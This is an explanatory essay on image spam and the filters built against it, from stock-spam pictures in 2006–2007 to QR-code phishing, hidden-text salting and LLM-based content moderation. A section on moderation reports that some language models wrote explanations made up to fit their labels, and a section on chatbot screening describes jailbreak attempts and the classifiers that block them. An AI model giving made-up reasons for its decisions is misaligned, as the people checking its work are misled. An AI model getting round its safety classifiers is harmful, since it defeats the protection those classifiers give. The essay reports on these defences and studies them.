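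Symantec counted the spam that its filters blocked, so better filters would not have directly reduced its figure for image spam. If the filters had caught more pictures while spammers sent the same number, the share of image spam would have risen. The decline therefore means that either spammers sent fewer pictures or the filters missed more of them. The second is unlikely, because Symantec's customers would have noticed many more pictures in their inboxes.

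The best evidence for the filter explanation is that spammers then moved to PDF files. In June 2007 they sent out an ordinary stock-spam picture inside a PDF. The fraud was the same and the recipient had to make an extra click to see the advertisement, so the change made sense only if it got the message past filters. Johnston also linked the move to improvements in image filtering.

### Did stock spam stop paying?

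Most image spam in late 2006 advertised cheap shares, according to Symantec, so anything that made this fraud less profitable would have reduced image spam.

Pump and dump works best with small companies whose shares few people trade, because a few new buyers can move the price. For example, shares in Apparel Manufacturing Associates closed at 6 cents on Friday, 15 December 2006, when only 3,500 were traded. Over the weekend, spammers promised that the price would reach a dollar. On Monday investors traded 484,568 shares and the price passed 19 cents. Two days later it reached 45 cents. By 27 December it was down to 10 cents, so anyone who had bought at the top had lost 78% of their money.

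The average gain was much smaller. In *Spam Works*, Frieder and Zittrain (2007) matched spam from January 2004 to July 2005 with the prices of more than 500 stocks. For stocks with an above-average amount of spam, a spammer who bought the day before the campaign and sold on its busiest day would have earned 4.29%, before trading costs. An investor who bought on the busiest day and sold two days after the campaign ended would have lost about 5.5%. The researchers searched only the messages' text, so their figures exclude image spam.

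A gain of 4.29% on a $50,000 investment is $2,145. That would pay for about 27 million messages at the retail price of $80 per million that Kanich and colleagues cite, slightly fewer than the June PDF campaign sent. A spammer who paid that price would have had little profit left, and even a modest fall in the average gain could have turned it into a loss. Spammers with their own botnets had larger profit margins.

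On 8 March 2007 the SEC suspended trading in 35 companies that spammers had promoted. The suspensions lasted ten business days, but the SEC (2007) reminded brokers that even after that they could not quote a price for these shares until they had met its rules on company information. A spammer who still owned the shares might therefore be unable to sell them for much longer than ten days. The finance professor Jayanth Varma argued in *SEC wants to hurt stock spammers* that the real aim was to cause spammers heavy losses. But spammers who had already sold lost nothing. The share price of Apparel Manufacturing Associates, for example, had collapsed ten weeks before the suspensions. For spammers who had sold in time, the suspensions were a warning that the SEC might freeze their next investment.

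In October the SEC (2007) announced that its action had worked and cited Symantec's finding that stock spam had fallen by 30%. Symantec had credited the SEC with the fall, but its only reference was the SEC's announcement of the suspensions. Neither organisation had tested whether the suspensions caused the fall.

*The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails* (Hu, McInish and Zeng, 2009) provides the most direct test, using 41,135 emails about 785 companies, collected between November 2004 and August 2007. The archive received an average of 51.1 stock spams a day before the suspensions and 7.6 afterwards, and the number of companies touted each month fell from 27.8 to 7.2.

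The price effect also disappeared. Before the suspensions, touted stocks beat the market by an average of 1.3% on the busiest day of a campaign. Afterwards they trailed it by 1.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Before the suspensions, trading in these stocks rose by about 260% on the busiest day of a campaign, but afterwards it did not rise significantly.

The evidence that returns fell is weak, because Hu and colleagues had 640 campaigns from before the suspensions and only 35 from after them. The shares were also volatile, so the true average effect after the suspensions could plausibly lie anywhere between −4.6% and +2.2%, a range that includes the earlier 1.3%. A direct test found no statistically significant change in returns (p = 0.54). The evidence on trading is stronger, because the smaller increase in turnover on the busiest day after the suspensions was statistically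 significant (p = 0.03).

The number of emails had also begun to fall before the SEC acted on 8 March. The archive contains 1,533 stock spams from January to August 2007. Even if all of them had arrived before that date, that would be only about 23 a day, less than half the earlier average. Yet Symantec recorded the peak of image spam in January 2007.

This suggests that the archive missed many pictures. The programmer Leonard Richardson built it from spam he collected from his own inboxes and from trap addresses. His *Stock Spam Effectiveness Monitor* (2004) explains that stock spam is easy to identify because it uses a distinct vocabulary, but a program that searches for words cannot find a stock tip in a picture. Richardson told Hu and colleagues that his method had not changed, but an unchanged method would still record a decline if spammers moved their text into pictures. Hu and colleagues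 acknowledge that changes in the archive could have affected their results.

The amount of spam in a single archive can also fluctuate a lot. On 6 August 2007, Richardson's program found 137 stock spams about two companies, or 9% of its stock spam total for the first eight months of the year.

The SEC's complaint figures support part of its claim. The public sent it 221,036 complaints about spam in December 2006 and 163,522 in January 2007, a fall of 26% before any suspensions. The number hardly changed in February, then fell every month from March to June, when it reached 69,967. Symantec also dates the marked decline in image spam from April. It attributes much of the January peak to Peacomm, the malicious program behind the Storm botnet, which was sending image spam at the time. The suspensions came too late to explain the January decline in complaints, but could have contributed to the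 steeper decline in April and May.

If they did, they did not end stock spam. The PDF campaigns began three months later, and complaints to the SEC rose to about 85,000 a month in July and August. The first PDFs promoted shares on the Frankfurt exchange, possibly to avoid the SEC, but by early July spammers were again promoting US-listed companies. In Symantec's figures, financial offers, which include loans as well as shares, still made up 18% of all spam in July, when image spam was down to 8%. If the two figures describe similar samples, at least ten percentage points of this spam must have used another format, so some spammers had evidently stopped using images but kept sending financial offers.

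### Were pictures too much work?

Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of a security company, offers another explanation in *Wham, Spam, Thank You Ma'am*. He says botnets and faster internet connections made it easier to send huge amounts of simple text than to design elaborate pictures. He points out that image spam fell from 40% to 6% or 7% of all spam even though filters still caught text more reliably than pictures.

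Suppose a picture message takes up 20 kilobytes and a text message 4, and a hijacked computer can upload 40 kilobytes a second. In 100 seconds it can send 200 pictures or 1,000 text messages. If filters let through 10% of the pictures and 1% of the text messages, 20 pictures or 10 text messages arrive, so spammers do better with pictures. If better filters let through only 4% of the pictures, 8 arrive, and spammers would switch to text even though each picture is still four times as likely to get through as a text message.

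But the lower cost of sending text cannot explain why the decline began in early 2007. Swidler says the growth in botnets that Postini saw began in September 2006, when image spam was still rising, and botnets sent it too. Sophos had even said that greater bandwidth made image spam practical, and the same development can't by itself explain both the rise and the fall.

The average spam message also grew before it shrank, because spammers were sending PDF files and spreadsheets in the summer of 2007. Kaspersky's explanation fits early 2008 better, when most messages were 2 to 5 kilobytes long. It helps explain why spammers went back to text after their experiments and why pictures did not return in large numbers.

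### The search for an undefended format

According to Commtouch's president, Amir Lev, spammers were "the ultimate in test marketers". They tried one format after another, measured the response and moved on. Researchers use the term displacement for such moves, in which abusers switch to another format or channel when one is blocked.

This explanation accounts for the steady total amount of spam and the order of events in 2007. But it would fit almost any order of events, since whichever format came next could count as the least defended. It also depends on the first explanation, because spammers had no reason to leave a format that still worked.

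Image spam took about a year and a half to grow from 1% of spam to half, and another six months to collapse. PDF spam rose and fell within about eleven weeks, and audio spam never became common. Bowers told Prince that how long a spam technique lasted depended on how much effort it took to get around the filters. Filter makers also had a head start with PDFs, because once they could extract a picture from the file, they could run it through the image filters they had already built.

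Image spam therefore most likely collapsed for a combination of reasons. Better filters made pictures less useful to spammers, and the SEC's action may have reduced stock spam. Because the two effects overlapped in the spring of 2007, the published figures can't show how much each contributed. Spammers then tried other attachments, and they had little reason to return to pictures because text and links cost little.

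### What the McColo shutdown can explain

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. The hijacked computers in those botnets stopped receiving commands, and spam volume fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, puts the drop at 70%.

The shutdown cannot have caused the collapse of image spam, which had fallen below a tenth of all spam sixteen months earlier. Total spam stayed level when spammers changed format in 2007, but it fell regardless of format in 2008 because they lost the machines that sent their mail. Google reported that spam had risen 156% from its low point by late January 2009, which brought it back to about 77% of its level before the shutdown.

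The McColo shutdown shows how much the measured drop in spam depends on where the spam is counted. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, measured a drop of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam, while other organisations reported drops of anywhere from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the lowest figures probably came from places that counted only the spam that got past the blocklists.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before McColo's shutdown, simple checks removed between 32% and 56% of each day's spam before it reached the content filter. The amount of spam also varied enormously from day to day, which Clayton took as a sign that a few senders sent much of it. After the shutdown, the daily totals were lower and much steadier.

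If sending was just as concentrated in early 2007, a few botnet operators could have quickly halved image spam's share by switching to a different template.

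## Pictures and hidden text in email after 2008

Image spam came back twice soon after its collapse. According to IBM, its weekly share of spam reached 13.5% in early October 2008 and 13% in late April 2009. It then stayed below 10% for more than four years.

### The return of December 2013

On 5 December 2013 spammers suddenly began sending large numbers of pictures again, all advertising medical products. They continued almost daily until 16 December, then paused until 23 December, when they began a massive new wave.

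This time the spammers hardly varied the pictures. They sent the same file for six days on average before replacing it. They also kept the same web domain for 3.7 days on average, although spammers normally abandoned an address within hours or even minutes. They put random text below the picture to mislead statistical filters. The text often came from Wikipedia and appeared in a faint colour that was hard to read.

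Exact hash matching, the simplest defence, would have worked well against these pictures. If a filter company had needed six hours to identify a new picture and distribute its hash, its customers could have blocked the picture for the remaining 96% of its six-day life.

IBM wasn't sure why the spammers were so careless. It suggested that, after five years, they might have assumed filters were no longer set up to handle large amounts of image spam. That assumption was plausible, because an administrator who saw almost no image spam had little reason to keep running a slow OCR plug-in. But IBM counted what spammers sent, not what reached inboxes, so its figures can't show whether filters had become less strict. The senders may also have been less skilled than those of 2006.

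### Neural networks for a fading problem

Researchers kept building image spam filters after most spammers had moved on. Many newer filters use a convolutional neural network, which scans a picture for local patterns such as edges, then combines these into larger patterns. The network learns from examples which patterns matter, whereas Gao and colleagues chose their colour and edge features by hand.

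In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection*, Sharmin, Di Troia and colleagues (2022) gave a convolutional neural network a shrunken copy of each picture and a version showing only its edges. On the collection that Gao and colleagues had gathered by 2008, the network classified 99.0% of the test pictures correctly. A support vector machine, a much older method, classified 97.5% correctly. The difference is about eight of the roughly 520 test pictures.

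The network did much worse on two collections that other researchers had made by altering spam to look legitimate. Its accuracy was 83.1% on the first, made by blending spam pictures with ordinary ones, and 67.7% on the second, made by removing the spam's background and laying the text over an ordinary picture. The support vector machine scored 67.2% on the second collection, so the network had lost almost all of its advantage. Both methods had probably learned mostly to tell photographs from drawn advertisements.

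An attacker can also calculate which pixels to change. Phung and Stamp (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, tested small computed changes against four networks. The changes cut the accuracy of one network to 8.4% and of another to 49.9%, but the other two still scored 94.3% and 98.7%. Phung and Stamp knew of no spammer who had used such changes, though they thought it highly likely that some soon would.

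### Databases of known images

Fuzzy hashing came into lasting use outside email. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid introduced PhotoDNA, which online platforms use to compare uploaded pictures with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children share the fingerprints, so a platform can check uploads without holding the known images. As in the spam filters, a fingerprint still matches after somebody resizes or recompresses the picture.

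A database of known items suits this task better than it suited spam. A spam template was useful for a few days or weeks, but an illegal image remains illegal and people may share it for years, so its fingerprint stays useful. Spammers could also replace a blocked picture with a new design for the same pills, whereas people who want to share a particular photograph can only alter it.

The slower pace also gives trained staff time to examine a picture before adding it. Spam filters had to learn new templates within hours, which made it easier for spammers to trick them into blocking company logos.

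But a permanent database keeps growing, and false matches increase with it. With Wang's thresholds, an innocent photograph would match about ten entries in a database of a million. Platforms therefore need much stricter thresholds. These are practical because many copies differ only in size or compression, whereas spammers randomised every copy on purpose. However, a strict threshold misses more of the heavily altered copies, and no threshold catches a picture that nobody has reported.

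### Pictures that carry a link

The most common successor to image spam in today's email is the QR code, a square pattern of black and white blocks that a phone's camera turns into a web address. The criminal puts a code in an email or attachment and gives the recipient a reason to scan it. The address leads to a fake sign-in page that steals the recipient's password. A filter that searches the text for links doesn't find the address. Microsoft notes that the criminal also benefits because the victim opens the page on a phone, which is often outside the employer's control.

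QR codes are made for machines to read, unlike the stock tips of 2006. Once a filter finds a code, it can decode the address exactly and check it against a list, as filters did with clickable pictures in 2003. The criminal can't distort the code much, because the victim's phone has to read it too. The hard parts are opening every attachment to look for codes and judging an address that isn't on any list yet.

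Matching the QR code against known pictures is less useful, because each new web address produces a new code and criminals can generate one for every recipient. The security company Mimecast found more than 1.7 million unique malicious QR codes in email between October 2024 and March 2025, according to APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. In one tax-themed campaign that Microsoft described in 2026, each document contained the recipient's name and each code contained the recipient's email address, so no two attachments were the same. A fuzzy hash might still recognise the rest of the document, but a blurred thumbnail of a malicious code looks much like one of a harmless code, such as the one on a concert ticket.

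Microsoft's quarterly series *Email threat landscape* (2026) has the most detailed recent counts. The table compares QR-code phishing with the company's rounded monthly totals for all email phishing.

| 2026 | QR-code attacks detected | All email phishing detected | QR-code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.6 million | 2.9 billion | 0.3% |
| March | 18.7 million | 2.6 billion | 0.7% |
| April | 17.4 million | 2.7 billion | 0.6% |
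| June | 8.3 million | 2.4 billion | 0.3% |

Even in March, the highest month in at least a year, fewer than 1% of the phishing emails Microsoft detected used a QR code. The true share may be higher, since Microsoft can't count the attacks it misses. By comparison, image spam made up half of all spam at its peak.

The fall in QR-code phishing after March followed a police and industry operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented ready-made phishing pages to other criminals. Microsoft and Europol disrupted it in early March, and by June the volume of phishing linked to it was 92% below its average for late 2025. Tycoon2FA's share of QR-code campaigns fell from 20% in March to 14% in June. If its share of messages was the same, its QR-code attacks fell from about 3.7 million to 1.2 million. That drop would account for only a quarter of the total decline in QR-code phishing.

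APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports* recorded a 9% fall in the use of QR codes in the last quarter of 2025, shortly before the sharp rise in early 2026. QR-code phishing fell again in the third quarter of 2026, although Microsoft saw email phishing overall rise sharply at the end of that quarter.

Criminals also change the type of file that holds the QR code, much as spammers changed file types in 2007. PDFs carried 79% of QR-code attacks in April and 58% in June, while the share of Word documents rose to 40%. Microsoft has seen attackers switch back and forth between the two formats over the past year. Codes in the body of the email made up 5% of attacks in March and then almost vanished.

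Spammers in 2006 borrowed only the distorted lettering of CAPTCHAs, but some criminals now put a full CAPTCHA in front of the fake sign-in page that steals passwords. A filter that decodes a QR code and follows the link may reach only the CAPTCHA, while a person solves it and continues to the sign-in page. Microsoft counted 11.9 million attacks with such CAPTCHAs in March and 2.2 million in June, but the number rose again in the third quarter.

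### Text that only the filter reads

Image spam contained words that the recipient could read but the filter could not. Senders can also hide text from the recipient while leaving it readable to the filter, for example by writing it in white on a white background or making it too small to notice. Security researchers call this "hidden text salting".

Innocent words look odd under an advertisement, so making them invisible keeps readers from noticing them. Senders can also add or change as much hidden text as they like without affecting the advertisement, whereas distorting a picture made it harder to read.

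In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), Betts, Biddle and colleagues looked for hidden text in a public archive of spam from 2003 to 2018. They made two lists of words for each email. For the first, they removed the formatting code and kept all the remaining text, as a simple filter might. For the second, they opened the email in a web browser, took a screenshot and ran OCR on it to get the words a recipient would have seen.

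They then measured how much the lists differed. If A is the set of words in one list and B the set in the other, the Jaccard distance is:

1 − (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in A or B)

The distance is 0 if the lists contain the same words and 1 if they have none in common. Suppose an advertisement shows 10 different words and hides 30 others. The lists share 10 words out of 40, so the distance is 0.75. Now suppose the advertisement has 20 different words and the spammer inserts a hidden character only in "mortgage", so the filter reads that word as two fragments. The lists share 19 words out of 22, so the distance is just 0.14, although the filter has lost the most important word.

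Because small distances can matter and OCR errors also create differences, the researchers checked the emails by hand. Of 984 emails, 370 (37.6%) contained hidden text:

- **Added paragraphs**, in 214 emails, gave the filter a block of unrelated text.
- **Disrupted words**, in 186, had hidden characters inside words that a filter might look for.
- **Inserted words**, in 23, broke up suspicious phrases. The researchers found none of these after 2011.

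Some emails used more than one method. One from July 2007 had a short visible invitation to click a link, along with hidden fragments of text about the programming language Java. The fragments might have helped it get past the filter of a programmer like Graham.

The 37.6% is not an estimate of how much spam hides text. Betts and colleagues sampled across years, message lengths and Jaccard distances to find as many methods as possible, so unusual emails were more likely to be selected. They also left out the 60% of emails in the archive that had no HTML to display and so could not hide text this way.

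Hidden text is still in use. The security company Cisco Talos reported an increase in January 2025, and its later *Too salty to handle* describes what its researchers found between March 2024 and July 2025. In one phishing email, the visible message was in English, but hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection. A filter that chooses its rules by language might then apply the wrong ones.

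Hidden text can be evidence of spam, just as damaged letters were in a picture. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. However, it compared emails that customers had reclassified to correct the filter, so the difference may not hold for ordinary mail. Legitimate senders also hide content. A newsletter may include separate layouts for phones and computers and show only the one that fits, and many marketing emails include an invisible image that records when somebody opens them. A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block these too.

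Cisco Talos recommends removing hidden text before any other filter examines the message. This is hard because the colour or size of a word may depend on instructions elsewhere in the email. For example, red text is visible on a white background but disappears if the sender places it over a red box. The filter has to render the message to find out reliably what the recipient can see.

### Drawing the message before judging it

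The VBSF filter, which Hossary and Tomasin published in December 2025, does this for every email. It has four steps:

1. It renders the email as a picture, with the fonts, colours, layout and attached images that the recipient would see.
2. It runs the OCR program Tesseract on this picture and passes the text to two classifiers. One is a naive Bayes filter and the other a decision tree, which sorts messages by a series of yes-or-no questions.
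3. Separately, it gives the whole picture to a convolutional neural network called VGG-19, which judges the email by its appearance.
4. It combines the three verdicts with logistic regression, a method that learns from examples how much weight each verdict deserves.

The first step defeats both kinds of trick. Invisible words don't appear in the picture, so they can't mislead the text classifiers, and OCR reads the words inside an attached image along with the rest. The last step resembles the vote in Wang's system, except that the filter learns the weights. Each verdict is either "spam" or "not spam", so there are only eight possible combinations, and the filter ignores how confident each classifier is.

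Hossary and Tomasin tested the design on 4,009 legitimate emails and 3,800 spam emails from the public Enron and SpamAssassin collections. They first compared how the same text classifiers performed on the email's source and on the OCR output.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the source text | Accuracy after rendering and OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 94% | 96% |
| Decision tree | 95% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 97% |
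| Support vector machine | 80% | 96% |
| AdaBoost | 96% | 96% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 89% | 91% |

Rendering helped five of the six classifiers, but usually by only one or two percentage points. The support vector machine gained 16 points, mostly because it had done badly on the source text. The complete filter reached 98.3%.

Most of the filter's mistakes were legitimate emails flagged as spam, the more harmful kind of error. Hossary and Tomasin give a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 0.5%. These rates and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the test mail. If about half of that mail was legitimate, as in the full collection, the filter wrongly flagged about 23 in every 1,000 legitimate emails. Graham's filter had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of his own legitimate emails.

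The 98.3% result also mainly measures performance on ordinary old spam, so it is weak evidence of how well VBSF handles the tricks it was designed to stop. The Enron and SpamAssassin collections date from the early and mid-2000s. Hossary and Tomasin added hidden words and similar tricks to a few of the emails, and most of these misled existing classifiers, but they did not report separately how VBSF handled them.

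They published no processing times either, and Betts and colleagues thought OCR might require too much computation for filtering live email. Microsoft (2026) says it screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day. If rendering and classifying one email took a second of processor time, screening them all would occupy about 60,000 processors full-time. In a cascade where faster tests classified 99% of the mail first, the rest would need about 600.

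A filter that renders emails must also choose which email program to imitate. Betts and colleagues excluded more than 134,000 emails that contained instructions for particular Microsoft programs, because these could make the same message look different in Outlook and Gmail. They excluded another 1.26 million that loaded pictures from the web, because the sender can change such a picture after the filter has checked it.

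To stop QR-code phishing, VBSF would also need a QR decoder, because OCR reads text, not QR codes. It would have to open PDF and Word attachments and render each page too, because nearly all the malicious QR codes that Microsoft detected in June 2026 were inside such files.

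## Language models as content filters since 2023

VBSF still classifies an email by comparing it with old examples of spam. A service can instead give a large language model a written rule and an item, and the model outputs whether the item breaks the rule. Platforms now use this method, called LLM-based moderation, on posts, advertisements and email. AI companies also use it on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

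### From a written policy to a label

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses a language model to moderate content. A program combines an instruction, the policy and the content into a single prompt. In the paper's example, the content includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The policy is a series of steps, which the model answers in order before giving a verdict of true or false.

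The model returns an explanation, a label and a probability that the content breaks the policy. The service sets a threshold for the probability, as Graham did when he treated anything above 0.9 as spam.

The threshold is hard to use with a model that reasons before it labels an item, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model writes it. The probability is then close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues tried running the model several times on the same item and averaging the probabilities, which helped slightly, with no further gain after about four runs. They also tried asking the model for a first decision, then for answers to simple questions such as whether the post contains a web address, and then for a final decision. On one task, this second method raised the detection rate from 5% to 59%.

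Both of those rates apply at 90% precision, meaning that nine out of ten items the model flags break the policy. Precision differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts that the model flags. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule. A filter with a 59% detection rate and 90% precision catches 590 of them and also flags about 66 permitted posts. One in ten of its removals is then a mistake, although its false positive rate is about 0.007%.

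A language model's explanations are useful to people who have to check a filter's decisions. Since July 2025, Microsoft's mail filter has used a language model to tell administrators why it classed a reported email as spam, phishing, bulk or clean (soumyamishra, 2025, *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*). But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Other models in the study kept writing well-organised explanations, but made them up to fit the label.

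### General models, trained classifiers and cascades

The simplest design is to put the policy in a general-purpose model's prompt without changing the model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) gives this method its name. The prompt can contain the policy alone or add a few examples of posts that do and don't break it.

Another design is a smaller model trained as a safety classifier. Traditionally, it learns from thousands of labelled examples, as spam classifiers do, and never receives the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a pair of publicly downloadable models that combine the two designs. OpenAI trained them for moderation in general, and they apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

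OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares them with the general models from which OpenAI made them. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and the detection rate (D):

F1 = 2 × P × D / (P + D)

| Model | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (general) | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (trained for moderation) | 82.9% | 79.9% |
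| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (trained for moderation) | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general) | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Training for moderation raised scores by 2.5 to 4.2 percentage points, and the small model then matched one six times its size. None of the scores is high by the standards of spam filtering. If precision and the detection rate are both 82.9%, the filter misses about one in six bad items, and about one in six of the items it flags is harmless. But toxic chat is harder to define than spam, and people disagree about the right labels.

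The last design is a cascade. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find related content. A larger model, Safety Reasoner, then checks that content against a detailed policy. In some recent launches, this reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

### What platforms report about posts and advertisements

Meta has made the most extensive publicly known shift to language models for content moderation. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced half of the company's requests for human review. Meta planned for them to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. People still write the policies, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

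In March, Meta (2026) published results from early tests. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. By November the company was reporting much smaller average gains, with the systems finding 10% more violations than human reviewers and making 13% fewer mistakes. The March figures evidently came from a task that suited the models.

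These figures are all comparisons, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes remain. A 13% reduction could take the error rate from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an absolute figure of under 0.1% of all content wrongly removed in a quarter, but this covers every kind of enforcement in late 2025, not language models alone. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

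Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts they should have left alone. Meta replied with the November averages. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that some teams had shrunk to half their former size, which made mistakes harder to correct. Meta and its employees could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in Amharic or in satire. A better average also doesn't help a user who can't reach anyone to appeal to. Meta says its systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

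Google uses its Gemini models to check advertisements. It blocked or removed over 8.3 billion in 2025, and over 99% of those that broke its policies never ran, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* (2026). Google can only count the bad advertisements it eventually found, so the 99% isn't a detection rate in the sense used for spam filters.

### What mail providers report

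The mail filters for which Google and Microsoft have published figures learn from examples of bad mail, so they belong with the trained classifiers. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam than before in Gmail. It is unclear what the 20% refers to. A filter that already catches 90% of spam can increase its catch by at most 11%, so Google must have meant a narrower category of spam or a period when the amount of spam was growing.

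Microsoft's figure is even harder to interpret. Cohen (2025) says in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* that the company's new model is 99.9998% accurate and blocks a million phishing emails a day. If the accuracy refers to those million emails, the filter wrongly blocks two a day. If it refers to all the mail that Microsoft screens, which the company now puts at 5.2 billion emails a day, the filter makes about 10,000 mistakes a day. Those could be missed phishing emails, lost legitimate ones or a mixture. Graham counted missed spam and lost messages separately, so we know more about how his filter performed.

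### Screening a chatbot

AI companies use the same kind of filter on their own chatbots, for example to stop people from getting help with biological or chemical weapons. People seeking such help use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the clearest published figures for any of these systems. The company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they required 23.7% more computing and made the chatbot refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. The current version adds about 1% to the computing required and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness.

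The false positive rate is therefore about the same as that of Graham's spam filter, but unlike Graham's, it comes from a large sample. The detection figures are less certain because they depend on the testers' skill, and nobody knows how many harmful requests pass unnoticed in ordinary use.

Much of the saving comes from reusing internal values that the chatbot has to compute anyway to produce a reply. A simple program called a probe checks these values for patterns that go with harmful requests, which adds almost no computation. Few other filters can use this method. A platform that checks its users' photographs, for example, has no such values to reuse.

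### Can these models read distorted text?

The OCR programs of 2006 had to separate the ink from the background and then one letter from the next, and spammers attacked both steps. Finding the letters was harder than identifying them. A vision-language model divides the picture into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and produces text from all of them together. It does this without using a single threshold to separate ink from background or having to locate where one letter ends.

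FuzzyOCR could recognise "inlestors" only because "investor" was on its list. A language model can also use the rest of the sentence, working out the damaged word from "attention all" before it and "and day traders" after it. This ability can also lead the model to produce a plausible word that isn't in the picture. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists such hallucinations among the known risks.

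There are good reasons to expect a big improvement, but the companies' documents contain surprisingly little measurement of it. Meta describes a system that recognised a fake sports shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. That requires combining pictures with text, but scammers want a fake shop's prices to be legible. Liu and colleagues tested a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on real posts, but their results cover the model's overall judgement and don't separately measure how well it read the text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that the company's downloadable models don't accept images. A service that used them on image spam would first need another program to extract the text, and any errors in that step would carry over.

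The Cagliari researchers' 2007 experiment, which used ten levels of damage, would be a good model for a new test of vision-language models. The test would need to compare the model with human readers, because a filter loses nothing by missing text that people can't read either. In October 2026 the Oversight Board was still asking the public for research on how language models moderate images, video and audio.

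### Judging a message that nobody has seen before

To catch image spam in 2007, a filter had to find a listed word, a familiar combination of words or a known copy of the picture. Visual classifiers could flag a new template, but only because it looked like an advertisement.

Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of separate communities, is replacing pattern matching with language models. Its older tool, Automod, looks for particular words, phrases or patterns. Its new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a community's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit tested Rules Hub in over 700 communities and that moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them.

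The post "Back from the coast, same menu as last month, message me for the blue ones" contains no word that a drug filter would list, but a model that also has the account's earlier posts could work out whether the writer sells pills or ceramics. Liu and colleagues include recent posts and the biography in their prompt for this kind of reason. Meta gives a similar example from account security. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile are each harmless, but its system identified the combination as a stolen account.

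The best detection rates that Liu and colleagues report at 90% precision were 85%, 64% and 59% on three tasks, so even the best missed about one violation in seven. The results depended heavily on training. With much smaller training batches, the detection rate on the first task was only 18%. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger current ones probably do better.

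OpenAI's hardest test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label is right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The models' accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. If a test used ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would get all ten right in 46% of cases.

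Meta claims that its systems adapt to new code words, slang and emoji, but the Oversight Board says that language models struggle with coded language, sarcasm and humour. Neither has published detection rates for such content. Still, a filter that catches 59% of violations on their first appearance does what no fuzzy hash could, because a fuzzy hash only recognises near-copies of content already flagged.

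### Rewriting the policy instead of retraining

A filter also has to keep up with changes. Liu and colleagues report that expert labels arrive slowly at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections takes several more weeks. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

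PDF spam rose and fell in about eleven weeks, so a classifier that needed expert-labeled examples could have arrived after the wave was over. Spam filters avoided this problem because spam traps supplied thousands of examples that no expert had to label. Platforms have no equivalent source of examples for subtle harassment.

When a model takes its policy as text, an edit to the policy applies to the next post. OpenAI reports that it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. This method no longer needs a large model. According to the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026), the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B in October 2026, and the model applies a plain-English policy to a message in under 50 milliseconds. Wang's three image filters took about as long per picture in 2007.

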